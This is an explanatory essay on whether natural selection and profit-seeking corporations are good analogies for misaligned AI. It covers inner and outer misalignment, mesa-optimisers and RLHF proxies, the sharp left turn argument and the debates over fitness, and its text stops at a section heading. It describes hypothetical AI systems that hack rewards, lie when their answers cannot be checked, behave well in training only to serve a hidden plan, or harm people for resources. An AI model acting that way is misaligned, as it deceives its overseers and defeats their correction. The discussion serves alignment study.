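# Evolution and corporations as analogies for misaligned AI

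## What the two analogies compare

People who argue that advanced artificial intelligence may not do what its makers want often use one of two analogies. In the evolution analogy, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced humans who use contraception. In the corporation analogy, societies charter firms expecting some benefit, but firms pursue profit even where it diverges from public welfare. Both analogies concern alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their designers intend.

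Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the usual contraception example. Humans pursue their own objectives, such as pleasure, love and curiosity. In the environment where humans evolved, pursuing them also led to more offspring. It no longer reliably does, because people use contraception. Similarly, a taste for sweet food once helped people find scarce nutrition but now makes them overweight. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, sets out the inference that many people draw: evolution determined what feels good to us and we do what feels good, yet birth rates are falling, so evolution failed and alignment must be hard. A stronger version, which *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* reports, adds that humans are the only known case of a process creating general intelligence, and that they did not adopt the target of that process, so nobody should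 expect alignment to happen by default.

DuPont is an unusually well documented example of the polluting firm. The American chemical company used a substance called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) draws on thousands of internal documents made public through lawsuits. By 1984, people inside the company knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year they learned that it had reached the drinking water of nearby communities. The heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but pay to cut emissions, or keep using it without paying to cut them. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping. They kept using it, did not invest in cutting emissions, and more than doubled production. By 2012, 3,500 of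 the 70,000 people drinking the water had been diagnosed with one of six conditions that an independent science panel linked to the emissions. Some of them would presumably have fallen ill anyway, since the conditions include high cholesterol.

Shapira and Zingales conclude that the decision was probably the best one for shareholders. DuPont began paying large sums only 33 years later, and $1 billion in 2017 was equivalent to about $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of roughly 7 percent a year. By their figures, polluting could be profitable even if executives foresaw a billion-dollar penalty, as long as they put the chance of detection and punishment below 19 percent. The documents show people choosing, under uncertainty, to continue with a profitable chemical and not to study it further, with no sign that anyone set out to harm the neighbours.

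In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, O'Reilly (2023) argues that companies, which the novelist Charlie Stross has called "slow AIs", already work under an overriding command to raise profits and shareholder value, and that they hurt people whose interests the command leaves out. O'Reilly worries that an AI system with a badly chosen objective would do the same, perhaps faster.

### The terms

An *optimiser* is a process that searches among options and keeps those that score higher on some measure. Route planners and the algorithms that train neural networks are both optimisers. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants. The *training objective* is the measure that determines what a search process keeps or changes in the system it builds. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal. It matches the goal in some circumstances but not in others. The *learned goal* is what the finished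 system pursues.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses a toy example to separate the training objective from the learned goal. An agent learns to navigate mazes and scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get identical scores, and training does not favor either. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, or it may go just as competently to the red objects. In the second case, the learned goal (red things) differs from the training objective (doors), and this gap is called *inner misalignment*.

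A small change to the example illustrates the other gap, *outer misalignment*, in which the training objective differs from the intended goal. Suppose the designer wanted the agent to get out of the maze, but the training objective rewards reaching any door, and some doors open onto cupboards. An agent that pursues doors perfectly can then earn full reward by walking into a cupboard. Making the agent adopt the training objective more faithfully would not fix this.

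Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the "base objective" and the learned goal the "mesa-objective". They reserve "optimiser" for a system that runs a search internally, guided by an objective it explicitly represents. They draw this distinction because a thing can serve a purpose well without pursuing a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but it doesn't search for anything. They consider most organisms closer to bottle caps than to planners. A plant, for example, runs on heuristics that selection has already filtered. Whether a given neural network has a learned goal is therefore an open question even if it performs well on a task, because the answer depends on how the network works internally.

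### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training starts with the prediction of text. The network receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. Its error, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed, so a confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. *Gradient descent* then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

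Δθ = −ε ∂J/∂θ

where θ stands for the parameters, J for the loss and ε for a small step size. The training program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody writes in rules for translation or arithmetic. GPT-2, an earlier model, acquired some ability to translate because its training text contained translations, and a network that can translate predicts such passages better.

Good prediction does not make a good assistant. As Hanada points out, a model fresh from this stage may answer a question by producing more questions of the same sort. Developers therefore continue the training on example instructions paired with suitable responses, and then turn to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates responses and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score often comes from human preferences. People look at two responses to the same prompt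 and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y is the response people preferred, y′ is the one they rejected, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Developers then train the language model to write responses that get a high r. They can do without the reward model when software can check the answer. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rule-based rewards for correct mathematics, working code and a set format, partly because it feared *reward hacking*, scoring well on the training objective in ways the designers did not intend.

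The developer wants a helpful and truthful assistant, but training relies on a chain of proxies in which the raters' choices stand in for that goal and the reward model stands in for the raters. Either proxy can fail. Raters may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow, or reward a wrong one that looks convincing. Hanada notes that if reinforcement learning goes on too long, the model can end up producing nonsense that the reward model still scores highly. These are outer failures, meaning faults in the measure. They are separate from the question of what the network comes to pursue, if anything, after training on that measure.

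### The three cases side by side

| Case | Who wants something, and what | What measure selects | What gets built | What it then pursues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Nobody | Reproductive success | Organisms, among them humans with brains that plan | Pleasure, love, curiosity, sweet food |
| Corporation | Society: goods, jobs, general welfare | Profit and shareholder value | A firm, with its managers, staff and routines | Largely profit, and partly the private ends of managers and staff |
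| Language model | The developer: a helpful, truthful assistant | Prediction error, then reward | A network with billions of parameters | Uncertain: perhaps the intended goal, perhaps reward, perhaps something that went along with reward in training |

Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the second column and the third. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the third column and the last.

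The evolution row has nothing in the second column because natural selection has no intention that the measure could fail to capture. It is a process in which some variants leave more copies than others. Dynomight's summary uses a common figure of speech when it describes evolution as "trying" to make us reproduce and "hoping" that pleasure will do the trick. Evolution can therefore illustrate only inner misalignment, and contraception is the wrong example to cite for the claim that designers will write down the wrong objective.

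A forum comment headed *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* fills in the row differently. It matches evolution with the whole field of machine learning research, and a person's learning within one lifetime, driven by dopamine and the like, with the training of a single AI system. This gives two gaps, one between what people value and what would maximise their future rewards, and another between what people value and what would maximise their genetic fitness. Evolution has the developer's role in this version but still has no intentions, and the commenter expects the corresponding gap between AI systems and their creators to be much smaller.

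With corporations, the main gap is the outer one, because profit is at best a proxy for what society wants from a firm. The abstract of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case*, an earlier version of the DuPont paper, rules out ignorance, an unexpected turn of events and bad governance as explanations for the pollution, and calls polluting a rational decision from the company's point of view. If that is right, DuPont competently pursued a measure that left out the harm to its neighbours.

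Corporations have inner gaps as well, because managers and staff may pursue their own interests instead of profit. Lawyers and economists call the resulting losses to owners agency costs, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies their analysis to AI. Closing the inner gap while the outer one stays open can make matters worse. A DuPont executive who had put the neighbours' health above shareholder value would have been misaligned with the firm's measure, but the town's water would have been cleaner. O'Reilly makes a related complaint that stock options give the people who are supposed to restrain a company the same reward function as the company.

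### What an analogy can do in an argument

An analogy can illustrate an idea, prove that something is possible, or give evidence of how likely it is. The similarity needed between the cases differs greatly among these uses, and much of the disagreement about evolution and corporations comes from people who have different uses in mind.

An analogy used as an illustration only has to show the structure of an idea clearly, and the causes behind it can be very different from those at work in AI. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution mainly as an illustration. In a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Matthew Barnett objects in *Against most AI risk analogies* that such comparisons, whatever the speaker intends, tend to leave listeners with a detailed but false picture of how AI systems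 will behave.

A single real case can prove that something is possible, as long as the case belongs to the class that the claim is about. Humans prove that a search process selecting on one measure can build a system that pursues another, provided that natural selection does select on such a measure and that humans do pursue other things. The usual candidate for the measure is inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effect on copies of its genes, including those in relatives. Extending the conclusion to language models requires either an argument that the differences between natural selection and gradient descent do not matter here, or an example from machine learning. DuPont proves that a capable and respected organisation can pursue its measure of success at grave cost to people whom the measure leaves out.

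An analogy has to meet the highest standard when it is used as evidence that misalignment is likely. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. People use contraception whether or not AI turns out to be misaligned, so this fact is evidence about AI only if the two cases share a cause, such as a general tendency of selection on a measure to instil something other than that measure. If the human outcome came from a peculiarity of natural selection, it is not evidence about AI either way. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* raises this kind of objection to a related argument, holding that human abilities shot ahead for reasons specific to evolution. Even with a common cause, one case is weak evidence. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from few trials, a single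 failure in a single trial raises the estimated failure rate from 1/2 to 2/3, and the rule assumes that the next trial is of the same kind.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates a claim about humans from a claim about AI. The first is that humans do not literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The author hopes the first claim is uncontroversial and sees more room to argue about the second. A reader can fully accept the first and still ask why AI training should turn out the same way.

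The choice of case matters too. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that might tear off your face as an adult, and Barnett asks why she did not pick a golden retriever. He says the chimpanzee and human evolution both serve well to show that misalignment is logically possible, but he sees no reason to prefer the frightening animal when judging whether it is plausible. The DuPont case poses a similar problem, since it is widely known because of how it ended. But Shapira and Zingales chose the company as a place where, under standard theory, serious misconduct should be least likely, and they make no statistical claim about how common such conduct is.

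How much an analogy should count also depends on what other evidence we have. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the evolution argument to estimating the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from the premise that most wars kill or wound fewer than a million people, when almost any direct evidence about that war would far outweigh the premise. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they think offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the matter, since they work on AI and are answering people who say that this work will destroy the world, but their demand for evidence is fair.

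Barnett's alternative to analogies was to argue from the details of AI systems, and he described his own expectations as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". A reader replied that the systems in dispute do not exist yet, and that extrapolating from today's models is also reasoning by analogy, with less visible steps. That seems mostly right to me, but today's models are closer to future models in how they are trained than apes or chemical companies are.

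## The argument from human evolution to misaligned AI

Writers who argue from human evolution to misaligned AI seldom state every step. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Natural selection favoured one thing, inclusive fitness.
2. It built minds that want other things, such as sweet food, sex and status.
3. In ancestral conditions, going after those other things raised fitness.
4. The two came apart once technology gave people options that their ancestors never had.
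5. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.

Only premise 5 is about AI. From these premises, proponents conclude that a capable AI system will also pursue something other than its training objective, and that the difference may stay hidden until the system has options it lacked in training.

### Sugar, from fruit to sucralose

The taste for sugar fits all five premises. It fits premise 1 because ancestors who liked sweet fruit got more energy and, on average, left more descendants, so the genes for that taste spread.

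But the trait that spread was a sensor on the tongue, wired to the brain's learning circuits, that makes people want more food like the sweet thing they just ate (premise 2). It works even in people who have never heard of a calorie. Taste does not track fitness itself. If it did, Yudkowsky and Grognor write in *Adaptation Executors*, someone who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

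Foragers who often went hungry benefited from eating all the ripe fruit they could find (premise 3). An observer at the time could not have distinguished a person who wanted sweetness from one who wanted calories or one who wanted descendants, because all three would have eaten the same fruit.

Then sugar became cheap. Ice cream has more sugar and fat than anything our ancestors ate, and the liking that once kept people alive now helps to make them ill. This change is too recent for selection to have altered the liking much (premise 4). People also choose drinks sweetened with sucralose because they taste sweet but provide almost none of the energy that made sweetness worth detecting. This is good evidence that people want the taste itself, but poor evidence that their fitness suffers, since a person with plenty to eat may be healthier for choosing the diet drink. A drive can lose its connection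 to what it used to track without harming fitness. Contraception affects the number of children much more directly, although how far humans miss evolution's objective is disputed.

For premise 5, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may have come to care about red barns, or to like smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from its owner instead, since any of these preferences would get the barn painted during training. The counterpart of sucralose would be a way of getting approving looks without painting a barn.

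### Where the premises come from

The claim about humans comes from evolutionary psychology and originally had nothing to do with AI. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) criticised colleagues who explained behaviour by how it raises an individual's fitness today. They thought this confused evolution's "goal" with the organism's own. In their view, people make this mistake because feedback in evolution looks a little like goal-seeking and some psychological mechanisms really do seek goals. On their account, past selection built the mechanisms that produce present behaviour, and that behaviour is adaptive only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the relevant respects.

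In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides called organisms adaptation-executers, a term AI writers still use, as opposed to fitness-maximisers. Their example is a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. A researcher who assumes people maximise fitness would ask how the salt helps her to reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, when humans evolved.

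They also made the bolder claim that, although a mind can have goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant", a goal like "maximize your fitness" was probably impossible to build into any computational system. Some biologists of the time disagreed. If the claim was right, it would be a poor reason to expect trouble with AI, because many training objectives are easy to represent, such as winning at chess. The argument therefore needs a different explanation of premise 2 that also applies to objectives a machine could represent.

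Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to readers interested in AI in November 2007, with the essays *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* and *Thou Art Godshatter* (GreaterWrong, 2007). In the second, he observed that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. That offers a simpler explanation of premise 2, since a brain cannot aim at something it has no way to represent. It also limits the comparison with AI, because the training data of a modern language model includes a good deal about how developers train language models. In *An Alien God*, from the same month, Yudkowsky warned against picturing one Evolution in charge of nature. Genes for catching rabbits spread among foxes while genes for escaping foxes spread among rabbits. The "one thing" in premise 1 is thus a single kind of measure, which applies to each population separately.

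One commenter objected to the contrast between executing and maximising. The commenter argued that Deep Blue, the chess computer, maximises the value of its position by executing instructions, and that organisms likewise maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations. Others replied that Deep Blue calculates the value of positions and picks its moves accordingly, whereas people do no such calculation about their genes. The reply seems right for the AI argument, which depends on what guides a system's behaviour when circumstances change, since a system can look like a maximiser as long as circumstances stay the same.

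The general idea about AI came later. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, probably from 2016 according to the LessWrong Wiki page of the same name, proposed that heavy optimisation pressure on a system can turn it into an optimiser itself, a "daemon" of the process that shaped it. Humans would be daemons of natural selection. The wiki also mentions a similar, earlier idea from Wei Dai on the SL4 mailing list. The Arbital article cautioned that although humans turned out more humane than natural selection, this is no good reason to expect the same of whatever emerges inside an AI. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues gave the idea its technical vocabulary and asked what conditions would make such an inner optimiser likely.

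In *Willpower, Human and Machine* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander writes that evolution first produced fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. More complicated animals acquired drives and worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. Evolution gave him hunger, for example, and he worked out that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

### From different goals to danger

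None of this means that the outcome will be disastrous, but two texts from 2022 argued forcefully that it will be. In one, Nate Soares described the *sharp left turn*, the hypothesis that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalise far beyond training while its good behaviour does not. In his account, apes ate because they were hungry, and could not have understood how eating served their inclusive fitness. Their human descendants can understand this, but they did not start eating or having sex for that reason. They used their greater intelligence to serve the drives they already had, for example by inventing condoms, and they would resist anyone who told them to give up good food and calculate their fitness instead.

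In June 2022, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. In point 16, on inner misalignment, he claims that training very hard on an exact loss function does not by itself make a system represent that loss internally and keep pursuing it in new circumstances. He cites humans as evidence. He also argues that a limited search settles on the first solutions that score well in training, and he expects those solutions to pursue something other than the loss. He thinks this is enough to defeat any proposal that assumes training on a simple concept produces a system that wants exactly that concept.

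Point 15 concerns when human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness. By Yudkowsky's rough dates, farming began some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, but the divergence did not follow straight away. It came later, during a burst of technology that included contraception and was very fast by the standards of natural selection. People had also begun to reflect on themselves more and to take more of their behaviour from culture, so many of the conditions tying their drives to reproduction failed at about the same time. If AI follows this pattern, good behaviour during a long period of growing ability would be weak reassurance about later behaviour. Whether AI abilities will jump in this way is a separate question.

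Yudkowsky also explains why he expects abilities and goals to behave differently. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to good behaviour on every case that comes up in training. He expects this of both natural selection and gradient descent. For example, selection would not correct a forager's desire for sweetness as long as it led the forager to fruit. This explanation is the strongest support for premise 5 in the list, because it identifies a cause that the two processes might share.

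His treatment of objections is weaker. He anticipates the objection that gradient descent differs from evolution, for instance because it has less of an "information bottleneck", and answers that people who raise it are neglecting the one observed case of an outer search producing a general intelligence. But the lack of other cases does not show whether the differences matter.

Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Earlier in the book, they say that engineers failed to craft AI but succeeded in growing it, using gradient descent to produce minds whose workings nobody needed to understand. Understanding AI's review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, describes the book's peacock example. Long, colourful tails make it harder for peacocks to escape predators, but they evolved because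 females came to prefer them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that rerunning evolution from very similar circumstances would give a wildly different result.

The peacock's tail shows that the products of selection are hard to predict, which is a different point from the one sugar supports. A male with a large tail finds more mates, so the tail does raise his fitness, and his goals need not have diverged from what selection favors. If a training process is equally unpredictable, designers cannot work out in advance which drives a system will have, and this would worry them even if the drives turned out well. The reviewer agrees that people will be unable to make AI models reliably follow human values. But he also uses unpredictability against another part of the book, arguing that if some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever, a superintelligent AI should not find it easy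 to design new organisms within a week.

### The weak and the strong version

The writer Kaj Sotala thinks that people conflate two claims when they cite evolution. The *weak version* is that a system's behaviour may depart from its training objective once circumstances change, by an amount that there is not yet enough evidence to estimate. The *strong version* is that human evolution shows that an AI will by default depart from its objective by a catastrophic amount. Sotala accepts the weak version but rejects the strong one, which he finds in Soares's essay and in points 15 and 16 of *AGI Ruin*. He thinks the strong version works only if evolution consistently selected for a single coherent thing and if modern behaviour is completely at odds with what our ancestors did, and he doubts both.

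A participant in the discussion replied that the weak version is the whole argument, and that it is enough even for a very sharp left turn. Some drives, such as the drive to breathe, specify behaviour almost completely. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, specify very little, so a person has to reason about how to act on them. When the facts change, such a drive can suddenly lead to actions that nobody has ever taken. For nearly all of human history no one could do anything meaningful towards eradicating a disease, and then people eradicated smallpox. An outside observer would have thought a new drive had appeared from nowhere, although the motives were ancient. On this account, the argument depends only on whether training can produce abstract drives, not on whether evolution had one objective or many.

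Sotala answered that behaviour can change enormously while the values behind it stay recognisable. People in the distant past hated disease, and if someone had told them of a powerful magic that destroyed a disease forever, they might have cheered. He thinks that if an AI extended its drives to new situations in that way, we would generally be happy with the result.

This answer depends on who is judging. Our ancestors would approve of ending smallpox because they had the same drives as the people who did it. The designers of an AI are in that position only if training gave the AI drives that they share, and according to the weak version, they cannot be sure that it did. An assistant that has learned to seek approval might extend this drive in a way that another approval-seeker would find natural but its designers would hate. On the other hand, the smallpox example shows only that behaviour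 can change quickly, not that the change will be for the worse.

The strong version therefore needs more than the evolution analogy can provide. *AGI Ruin* supplies the missing step with a separate argument based on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and prevent interference. An AI that wants paperclips might harm people without hating them, because it could use the atoms they are made of. Yudkowsky also sets a very low bar for success, counting alignment as solved if anyone survives. Predicting failure by that standard requires believing that AI systems will acquire unintended goals, that those goals will leave no room for people, and that the systems will be powerful enough to act on them. The examples of contraception and sweeteners are relevant to the first belief but have almost no bearing on the other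 two.

### Whether the human case adds any evidence

Even the weak version of the argument may not depend on the example of human evolution, because many goals can fit the same training, as with the red doors in the maze. If developers reward a system for answering truthfully when they know the answer, they could get a truthful system or one that lies when they cannot check. Which one they get depends on the learning method's *inductive biases*, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training equally well.

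The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel accepts that this is a reason for concern, but he suspects that the observation that humans care about things besides their genes adds nothing to it. If humans cared only about maximising their genetic fitness, he says, that would probably make him more worried about AI. This is a problem for anyone who cites humans as evidence that AI is dangerous, because an observation and its opposite cannot both raise the probability of the same conclusion. If learning that humans cared only about genetic fitness would raise the probability of danger, then learning that they care about other things must lower it slightly.

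Garfinkel prefers to look at how particular human dispositions have carried over to new conditions, using violence as his example. Ancestors who attacked people at random often died or became outcasts, but violence also sometimes helped them. On high-end estimates, the average ancestor killed about a quarter of a person. Most people today have a strong aversion to murder and will give up a lot to avoid committing it. But the aversion gives way when the incentives are strong enough, a small minority hardly feel it, and it fades as the method of killing becomes less like anything in the ancestral environment, so people find it easier to kill with a drone strike than with a rock. Garfinkel gives human evolution perhaps a B-minus as a model for producing AI systems that do not murder, and finds the case somewhat reassuring overall.

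A respondent told him that "somewhat" is too much, arguing that AI systems will not develop in situations like those of early humans and that the human case is not much evidence of anything once someone understands the abstract argument. The respondent would rather ask Garfinkel's questions about language models, since we know far more about their training data than about the conditions in which humans evolved. But the respondent did see one use for the evolution example, as a counterexample to the assumption that, of the many goals that fit the training, the simplest will be the one the designers intended. This is a smaller role than Yudkowsky and Soares give the example, and it seems about right, because it requires only that such a result can happen.

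The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what motives selection would favour if it went on for much longer. The familiar version of the argument looks at humans soon after contraception arrived, when selection has had little time to respond to it. One commenter on Sotala's argument predicts that, if present conditions lasted for enough millennia, evolution would gradually produce men who crave babies and flock to donate to sperm banks. Premise 4 would then describe a temporary state, and the lesson for AI might be to train for longer and on more varied situations.

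Selection for many descendants would also favour motives other than a craving for babies. A person who wants to found a dynasty might have twenty children because the plan requires them. As long as the dynasty needs heirs, selection would favour this person just as much as one who loves children for their own sake. More selection removes the motives that lead to few descendants but keeps every motive that leads to many. In the same way, an AI that behaved well in training because good behaviour served some further plan would survive longer training. This is a thought experiment, since nobody has watched selection act on planning minds for that long. The outcome depends on which motives arise in the first place and on whether conditions stay the same while selection acts on them.

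## Whether evolution has an objective that humans fail to meet

Two of the evolution argument's premises are that natural selection favoured one thing, inclusive fitness, and that modern humans no longer do much to promote it. Some critics reply that selection never had a single objective, while others say that it did and that humans meet it extremely well. Both replies depend on what biologists mean by fitness.

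### Fitness and inclusive fitness

On the simplest definition, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves in the next generation. Kaj Sotala gives an example in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. If 1 percent of a peppered moth's offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, average fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene for dark colouring that raises survival to 1.33 percent raises fitness to 4. If the two variants start out equally common, the dark one makes up almost 90 percent of the population seven generations later. This result depends only on the ratio of the two fitnesses, so with fitnesses of 0.3 and 0.4 the dark moths would take over just as quickly while the population died out.

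Counting an individual's own offspring misses the help it gives to relatives, who carry many of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness as a remedy. As *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* explains, he started from an individual's number of adult offspring, took away whatever was due to other individuals, and added the benefit or harm that the individual did to the offspring numbers of others. He weighted each of these effects by relatedness, r, which is 1 for identical twins, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 0 for a random member of the population. Hamilton's rule follows from this. Selection favours helping a relative when

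rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up and B is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result.

Suppose a woman forgoes one child, and the time she saves lets her sister raise three more. Her relatedness to her sister (r) is 0.5 and the benefit (B) is three children, so rB is 1.5. This exceeds the one child she forgoes, so genes that dispose people to help like this would spread. If the sister raises only one more child, rB is 0.5 and the genes would decline. If the woman helped a first cousin instead, the cousin would have to raise more than eight extra children for the genes to spread. For a childless aunt, B does not include nieces and nephews who would have been born anyway.

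Selection spreads heritable traits, and the molecule that carries them matters only as a means. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that DNA takes few resources to make, so if selection simply favoured more copies of the molecule, animals could duplicate their genomes several times in every cell. They don't, because the extra copies would not produce any more animals. The essay uses this against the claim that humans may care about passing on their traits but not their genes, since having children who inherit one's traits is how one passes on genes. That seems right, so people's indifference to DNA is poor evidence that they fail to meet evolution's objective. The better question is whether they have as many surviving descendants as they could.

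### Whether selection makes fitness rise

George Price, a population geneticist, found an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable character, such as height, and z̄ is its average. An individual's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population average. The first term is the covariance of fitness and the character, which is positive when individuals with more of the character leave more offspring. In the second term, Δz is the difference in the character between a parent and its offspring, and E averages these differences, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission. The equation is not specific to genes, so economists can also apply it to firms.

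In an invented population of four plants that reproduce without mating, two are 1 metre tall and leave one seedling each, and two are 3 metres tall and leave three seedlings each. The average height is 2 metres and the average number of seedlings is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The covariance is the average of four products, each of which is a plant's difference from the average height multiplied by its difference from the average relative fitness. Every product is 0.5, so selection adds 0.5 metres to the average height. If poor soil also leaves every seedling 0.2 metres shorter than its parent, the second term is −0.2, and the average should rise by 0.3 metres. The seedlings' heights match this, since two seedlings of 0.8 metres and six of 2.8 metres average 2.3 metres.

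According to Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance cannot be negative, selection on its own never lowers average fitness.

The qualification "due to natural selection" is essential. Suppose this time that the seedlings inherit their parent's height and seed output exactly. The variance of the four relative fitnesses is 0.25, so selection should raise average fitness by 25 percent, from 2 seedlings to 2.5. The next generation has two short plants that would leave one seedling each and six tall ones that would leave three each, for an average of 2.5. But the additional tall plants also cast more shade. If this reduces every plant's output by one seedling, the short plants leave none, the tall ones leave two each, and the average is 1.5. Selection raised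 the average by 0.5 and the shade lowered it by 1, so the population is less fit than before even though the fittest plants spread.

Gardner gives the same kind of example with selfish animals. Each does better by being more selfish, so selfishness spreads and everyone ends up with worse neighbours. According to Gardner, biologists long misread Fisher's theorem as a claim about the total change in fitness from one generation to the next. When simple models showed that average fitness could fall, many concluded that the theorem was wrong. Price showed in 1972 that it was correct about the part of the change that Fisher had meant. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Grafen (2020) derives a formula for the total change, adding terms for a deteriorating environment, crowding, new mutations and selection for middling values of a trait.

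Biologists still disagree about whether any of this justifies saying that selection maximises something. Gardner thinks it does, in the sense that organisms come to look designed to maximise their inclusive fitness, though they don't do so perfectly. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that neither Fisher's theorem nor later attempts to link gene frequencies with optimal choice establish a biologically significant maximisation principle. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, concede the technical problems but defend the idea as a working tool, and think the study of social behaviour would be more or less impossible without it.

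This dispute matters less to the AI argument than it might seem to, because the argument requires only that selection at least approximately favours variants with higher inclusive fitness in the current population. Everyone in the dispute could accept this, and nobody in it claims that a population's fitness has to rise over time.

### Whether selection has one target

Sotala objects that even this rule does not give selection a single target. In his view, selection acts on particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and starts with 100 moths, in which the gene for paleness has a frequency of 60 percent. The breeder lets all the pale moths reproduce, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and the frequency rises to 67.5 percent in the next generation. If every moth that breeds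 passes on a hundred copies of its genes, the fitness of the pale gene is 45 and that of the dark gene is 32.5. The breeder is optimising for pale moths, and the two fitness values measure how strongly. It would be odd to say that the breeder is optimising for fitness. Sotala adds that the equations stay the same if hungry birds select the moths instead.

Natural selection can also favour a trait at one time and remove it at another. Some bacteria produce a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. While such bacteria are rare, the toxin helps them by killing competitors. Once they have taken over, every survivor is immune and making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that make only the antidote. When hardly any bacteria make the toxin, the antidote becomes a waste too, and selection removes it. The population is then defenceless, so bacteria that make both regain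 their advantage and the cycle restarts. Sotala contrasts this with training an AI to classify pictures, where the developers keep the criterion constant. He argues that if the analogy with evolution holds at all, AI systems should be more likely than humans to do what their training selected for.

A commenter on the essay replied that a shifting target is normal in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several systems learn by playing against one another. Early in training, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo might have earned reward with a tactic that beat weak opponents, then stopped earning it once the opponents learned to defend against that tactic. The commenter also rejected the comparison with the breeder, because a breeder picks a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce, whereas in the wild a colour becomes common because the surroundings determine which moths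 survive and reproduce.

Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whatever tactics that required. A program equivalent to the bacteria would be rewarded for winning until it won consistently, then for losing until it lost consistently, and so on.

This answer puts the comparison at the wrong level. Making the toxin corresponds to a tactic, while leaving more copies than one's rivals corresponds to winning. A biologist who knows that bacteria that leave more copies spread in every phase of the cycle can predict when the toxin will appear and vanish, which someone who thinks selection switches between traits at random cannot do. Premise 1 therefore still holds as a claim about a constant measure, although the traits that score well on it keep changing.

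Sotala's better point is that such a process can instil a goal only if the system can recognise what it is aiming at. AlphaGo could in principle come to aim directly at winning positions because it can recognise them, but for nearly all of human history nobody could recognise inclusive fitness. Selection could, however, favour caring about one's children, and people still do. Sotala thinks that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting for care for children than like optimising apes for fitness, and he takes the human case as weak evidence that such care would last as abilities grow. But selection would have equally favoured foragers who fed their babies for some other reason, so the human case does not show that an AI would end up caring.

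### Whether small families serve fitness

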